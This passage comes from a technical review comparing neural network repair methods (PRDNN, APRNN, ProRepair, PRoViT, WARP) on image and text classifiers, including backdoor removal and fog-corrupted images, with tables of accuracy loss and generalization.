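| 752 | 7 of 10 | 5.3 | 58.8 | 13.4 |

Sotoudeh and Thakur found that repairing later layers gave consistently lower drawdown, while repairing early layers could do much more damage. They suggest concentrating on later layers when repairing ImageNet networks. They measured drawdown on only about 500 photographs, so one percentage point is about five images, and small differences between layers mean little. They had no generalization set, because natural adversarial examples have no common feature that a repair could generalize.

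With all 752 images, the solver timed out on one layer and proved that two others could not be repaired. The paper does not name these layers. A convolutional layer can have few weights, and 752 images with nine possible labels impose 6,016 conditions, so the two layers may have been too small. The proof applies only to PRDNN's decoupled network, in which an unchanged copy determines which ReLUs are on. In the ordinary network, changing the same layer could also switch ReLUs on or off, so a repair might succeed there.

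The advantage of repairing later layers does not always extend to the last one. On the lines from clear to foggy digits, repairing the second-to-last layer did less damage than repairing the last layer. In the collision-avoidance network, however, PRDNN could repair only the last layer.

### Moving the features instead of the boundaries

Ma and colleagues take the opposite approach with a tool called ProRepair. It freezes the later layers and changes the backbone, so that a misclassified image gets features that the later layers already classify correctly. To give the backbone something to aim for, ProRepair computes a target box in feature space for each image:

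1. Draw a small box around the image's current feature vector.
2. Compute linear lower bounds on the correct label's lead over each rival throughout the box.
3. If no lead can be negative anywhere in the box, stop and use this box as the target.
4. Otherwise, add up the bounds for the rivals that could still win, move the centre of the box to the corner where this sum is largest, and return to step 2.

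Suppose there are two features and the correct label's lead over the only other label is h1 − h2. A misclassified image has features (1, 1.5), which give a lead of −0.5. If the box extends 0.1 in each direction, its lowest lead is 0.2 below the lead at its centre. Each move adds 0.1 to h1 and subtracts 0.1 from h2, which raises the lead at the centre by 0.2. The target is the box reached after four moves, which is centred at (1.4, 1.1) and has a lead of 0.3 at its centre and at least 0.1 throughout.

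Gradient descent then changes the backbone to move each image's features towards the centre of its box, and stops when the network classifies every listed image correctly. In experiments that used single points as targets instead of boxes, the repaired networks kept their accuracy but generalized less well. The training objective includes only the listed images, so whether other images keep their labels has to be tested experimentally.

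To repair a region, ProRepair uses linear bounds to look for the input that most violates the requirement. It repairs that input as a single image and then runs a verifier on the whole region. If the proof fails, it cuts the region in two and repeats the process, up to 10,000 pieces.

### ProRepair's results

Ma and colleagues' main test concerns *backdoors*. An attacker adds images with a trigger, such as a small white square in one corner, to the training data, so that the network later gives any image with the trigger the attacker's chosen label. The repair set contains 50 such images with their true labels. In their illustrative case, APRNN lowered accuracy on ordinary images by nearly 40%, while ProRepair lowered it by 1.5%. APRNN left the features unchanged but shifted the boundaries between labels, so formerly separate groups of images merged.

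The full comparison covers three attacks on four datasets of small images: house numbers, German traffic signs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It uses ResNet18, which has about 11 million parameters, and VGG networks with 11 or 16 layers. The table shows averages over successful repairs.

| | ResNet18, APRNN | ResNet18, ProRepair | VGG, APRNN | VGG, ProRepair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful repairs | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
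| Average drawdown | 12.2 | 2.1 | 62.8 | 1.6 |
| Range of drawdown | 0.7–40.1 | 0.1–4.9 | 39.0–92.2 | 0.2–3.1 |
| Average generalization | 6.9 | 68.5 | 14.4 | 65.2 |
| Time | 11–29 min | 1–2 s | 2–11 min | 1–2 s |

ProRepair did better on nearly every measure, although APRNN lost less accuracy in two of the ResNet18 repairs. Ma and colleagues also repaired networks with six or nine hidden layers, using 100 images at a time of handwritten digits with artificial disturbances such as fog. ProRepair lost 1.8 points of accuracy on average, compared with 9.0 for APRNN and 10.4 for PRDNN. Networks repaired with ProRepair classified 85% of other disturbed digits correctly, compared with 72% for APRNN and 67% for PRDNN.

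These comparisons do not test last-layer repair directly. Ma and colleagues looked for the layer on which PRDNN and APRNN worked best, which may not have been the last one. In the larger networks, they also let these tools change only some rows of the layer's weight matrix (rows 400 to 800 for VGG). Each row usually holds the weights of one output. If that is true here, those rows cannot be in the last layer, because none of the four datasets has more than 100 labels.

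ProRepair's advantage over APRNN in repairing regions is largest when many inputs vary. On a digit classifier with 16 varying pixels, APRNN took over 12,000 seconds on average and lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, while ProRepair took less than a second. In another test, ProRepair made all 36 collision-avoidance networks satisfy a safety rule, while APRNN did so for eight. On a small convolutional CIFAR-10 network with changes of up to 2/255, ProRepair repaired all 50 test regions when 20 pixel values varied and 41 of 50 when 160 varied. It also repaired 49 of 50 cases in which all 784 pixels of a digit could vary by up to 0.001.

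The comparison with APRNN understates how much repairing only the head can achieve. Tao and Thakur's PREPARED repaired 50 CIFAR10 boxes by changing only the head. Every pixel value could vary within these boxes, though the boxes were narrower and the network was easier to bound.

Other researchers edit inner layers of vision transformers without proofs. In *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025) work with *attention heads*, which are parallel units of self-attention inside an encoder layer, unrelated to the classifier's head. They find that self-attention influences predictions more than the encoder's two-layer networks do. Their method finds the attention heads most responsible for an error, removes the corresponding features, and learns a matrix that adjusts the image's representation to limit the effect on unrelated images. They report better generalization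 and fewer side effects than earlier editing methods for vision transformers, but offer no guarantee. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (2024) trains a second network to choose which parameters to change. Its evidence is also experimental, and it leaves editing many images at once to future work.

### Heads with only two labels

Hsu and colleagues chose the layer before the head for their tool, WARP, because a head with few labels has little freedom. With two labels and 768 features, only 769 numbers in the head affect the prediction, whereas the layer before it has 589,824 weights.

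WARP's results suggest that the number of parameters is not the whole explanation. At each step, WARP allows only a small subset of the possible changes to the layer. Under the tightest restriction tested, the solver chose only 768 numbers per step, slightly fewer than it could choose when repairing the head. It still repaired all 108 texts for DistilBERT in four steps, with conditions to preserve the labels of 800 others. This may be because the activation function after the repaired layer lets the same change affect different texts differently, which a change to a linear head cannot do.

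Hsu and colleagues did not try to repair the same texts by changing only the head. They also report no experiment to support their statement that PRoViT's combination of fine-tuning and solving fails on text classifiers. They identify a real constraint on small heads, but how much it matters in practice is still untested.

### ResNet152 and VGG19

Nawas and colleagues also ran PRoViT on two convolutional networks, using the same kind of repair sets as for the transformers. The table shows each variant's drawdown.

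| Labels | ResNet152: linear program | ResNet152: fine-tuning | ResNet152: combined | VGG19: linear program | VGG19: fine-tuning | VGG19: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 11.28 | 77.92 | 77.87 | 1.03 | 56.01 | 45.97 |
| 8 | 13.46 | 77.83 | 77.58 | 1.15 | 58.59 | 47.74 |
| 12 | 18.21 | 77.54 | 77.24 | 1.36 | 53.09 | 46.28 |
| 16 | 21.28 | 77.34 | 76.97 | 1.82 | 40.86 | 44.35 |
| 20 | 20.54 | 77.27 | 76.70 | 1.86 | 38.47 | 40.51 |

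With four labels, the repairs generalized about as well on ResNet152 and VGG19 as on the transformers. The linear program gained 52.9 points on ResNet152 and 50.1 on VGG19, but with 20 labels the gains fell to 29.1 and 22.2 points.

After its head was fine-tuned on four labels, ResNet152 correctly classified about 196 of the 50,000 validation images, just below the 200 that have those labels. The network evidently predicted one of the four repaired labels for almost every image, and usually predicted the right one when the image had one of them.

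The combined variant runs only one iteration of fine-tuning before the solver, yet it damaged ResNet152 almost as much as full fine-tuning did. The fine-tuning steps may therefore have been far too large for this network, and a lower learning rate could shrink the gap between architectures. The linear program has no learning rate, so its results are better evidence of a real difference between them.

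Nawas and colleagues conclude that last-layer repair suits vision transformers better than other networks. The results for ResNet152 support this, but those for VGG19 weaken it considerably. When repaired with the linear program, VGG19 lost between 1.03 and 1.86 points, or about 515 to 930 validation images. This is far more than the transformers lost in the main experiment (at most 0.05 points), but less than the 3.24 points that ViT-L/32 lost when Nawas and colleagues fine-tuned its head on 20 labels. The owner of a VGG19 network could reasonably accept such a repair.

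### Possible explanations

Nawas and colleagues leave the cause of the difference between architectures to future work. The next table sets some likely causes beside the results.

| | ViT-L/32 and DeiT | ResNet152 | VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of features | 1,024 and 768 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
| Features can be negative | Yes | No | No |
| Layer normalization before the head | Yes | No | No |
| Accuracy on repair sets beforehand | 16–24% | 10–12% | 7–9% |
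| Drawdown of the linear program | At most 0.05 | 11–21 | 1–2 |

The number of features cannot explain the whole pattern, because the transformers have the fewest features and the smallest losses.

Non-negative features could make a repair spread to more images. If a feature is never negative, raising a label's weight on it raises that label's logit on every image where the feature is positive and lowers it on none. In a transformer, the same change lowers the logit on images where the feature is negative. But VGG19's features are also non-negative, so this can't be the full explanation. Another factor may be that VGG19's features contain more zeros. They come directly from a ReLU, whereas ResNet152 averages each feature over 49 positions and gets zero only if all 49 values are zero. A change to one weight would then affect fewer images in VGG19.

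Solving times slightly support this conjecture. With 2,000 images, the linear program took 621 seconds for VGG19 and 1,851 for ResNet152, although VGG19 has twice as many features. Zeros make a linear program smaller, which could explain the difference. With 10,000 images, however, both took about 12,850 seconds.

Normalization could matter because it limits the length of a transformer's feature vectors, which also limits how far a repair can move any logit. If fog halved the length of a feature vector in a network without normalization, the solver would need a weight change twice as large to correct the foggy image, and that change would have twice the effect on the clear one. It is a guess that fog shortens ResNet152's features in this way. VGG19 also lacks layer normalization, so this cannot be the whole explanation either.

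Perhaps the repair images are harder to separate from other images in ResNet152's feature space. Accuracy before the repair is a poor measure of this, since VGG19 started with the lowest accuracy and still lost much less than ResNet152. A better measure would compare the size of the weight change with the top class's lead over the other classes on ordinary images before the repair, but Nawas and colleagues do not report this comparison.

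ResNet152's features contain enough information to tell the labels apart, because its original head was right on 78.3% of validation images using the same features. Researchers who train new heads on frozen backbones, as in the CanViT experiments, normally use images of all 1,000 labels. PRoViT's repair sets have at most 20 labels in these tests, and its linear program has no constraints that protect images with other labels. Adding some ordinary photographs with those labels to the repair sets might reduce ResNet152's losses considerably, though this is also untested.

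Differences in training may matter as much as architecture. The accuracy of 78.312% matches PyTorch's older ResNet152, trained with a simple procedure, while the ViT-L/32 accuracy matches a PyTorch model trained with much heavier image augmentation and softened labels. PyTorch also supplies a ResNet152 trained with a newer procedure, so repairing both versions would help separate the effects of training and architecture.

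### Why the experiments disagree

Whether repair harms VGG or ResNet networks more varies between experiments, so an owner can't predict the harm from the architecture's name alone. VGG19 lost less accuracy than ResNet152 with PRoViT's linear program, and also when Tao and colleagues repaired 50 images with APRNN. In Ma and colleagues' backdoor tests, however, APRNN did much more damage to the VGG networks than to ResNet18.

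One reason is that backdoors and fog cause different errors. An attacker trains the network to respond to the trigger, so the features of a triggered stop sign may closely resemble those of images with the attacker's chosen label. A new head would then have to separate nearly identical features, whereas changing the backbone can remove the response to the trigger. Fog may hide part of a sign but leave features that still distinguish it from other objects. These differences would favour ProRepair on backdoors and PRoViT on weather, although ProRepair's good results on foggy digits show that changing the backbone can also work on weather.

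The number of labels also differs. PRoViT changed at most 20 of 1,000 columns in its main experiment, and drawdown was averaged over images from all 1,000 labels. With only ten labels, as in CIFAR-10, an error that affects a few labels changes the average much more.

The choice of images to preserve can matter more than the choice of layer. When Hsu and colleagues repaired DistilBERT without listing any texts whose labels had to stay the same, its accuracy on other texts fell to 0.8%. Because there are only two labels, the repair had reversed almost every answer. Listing 50 texts to preserve raised accuracy to 52.9%, and listing 800 raised it to 91.4%. All of these repairs changed the same inner layer. Neither PRoViT's linear program nor ProRepair includes such a list, so their drawdowns may be due as much to this omission as to the layers they change.

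A direct test would use PRoViT and ProRepair to repair the same ImageNet transformer on the same foggy photographs, with the same list of images to preserve. Ma and colleagues have already run ProRepair on small convolutional networks with GELU, the activation function used in vision transformers. For a finite repair set, ProRepair needs bounds only for the frozen layers after the backbone. If the head were the only such layer, ProRepair would not have to bound self-attention.
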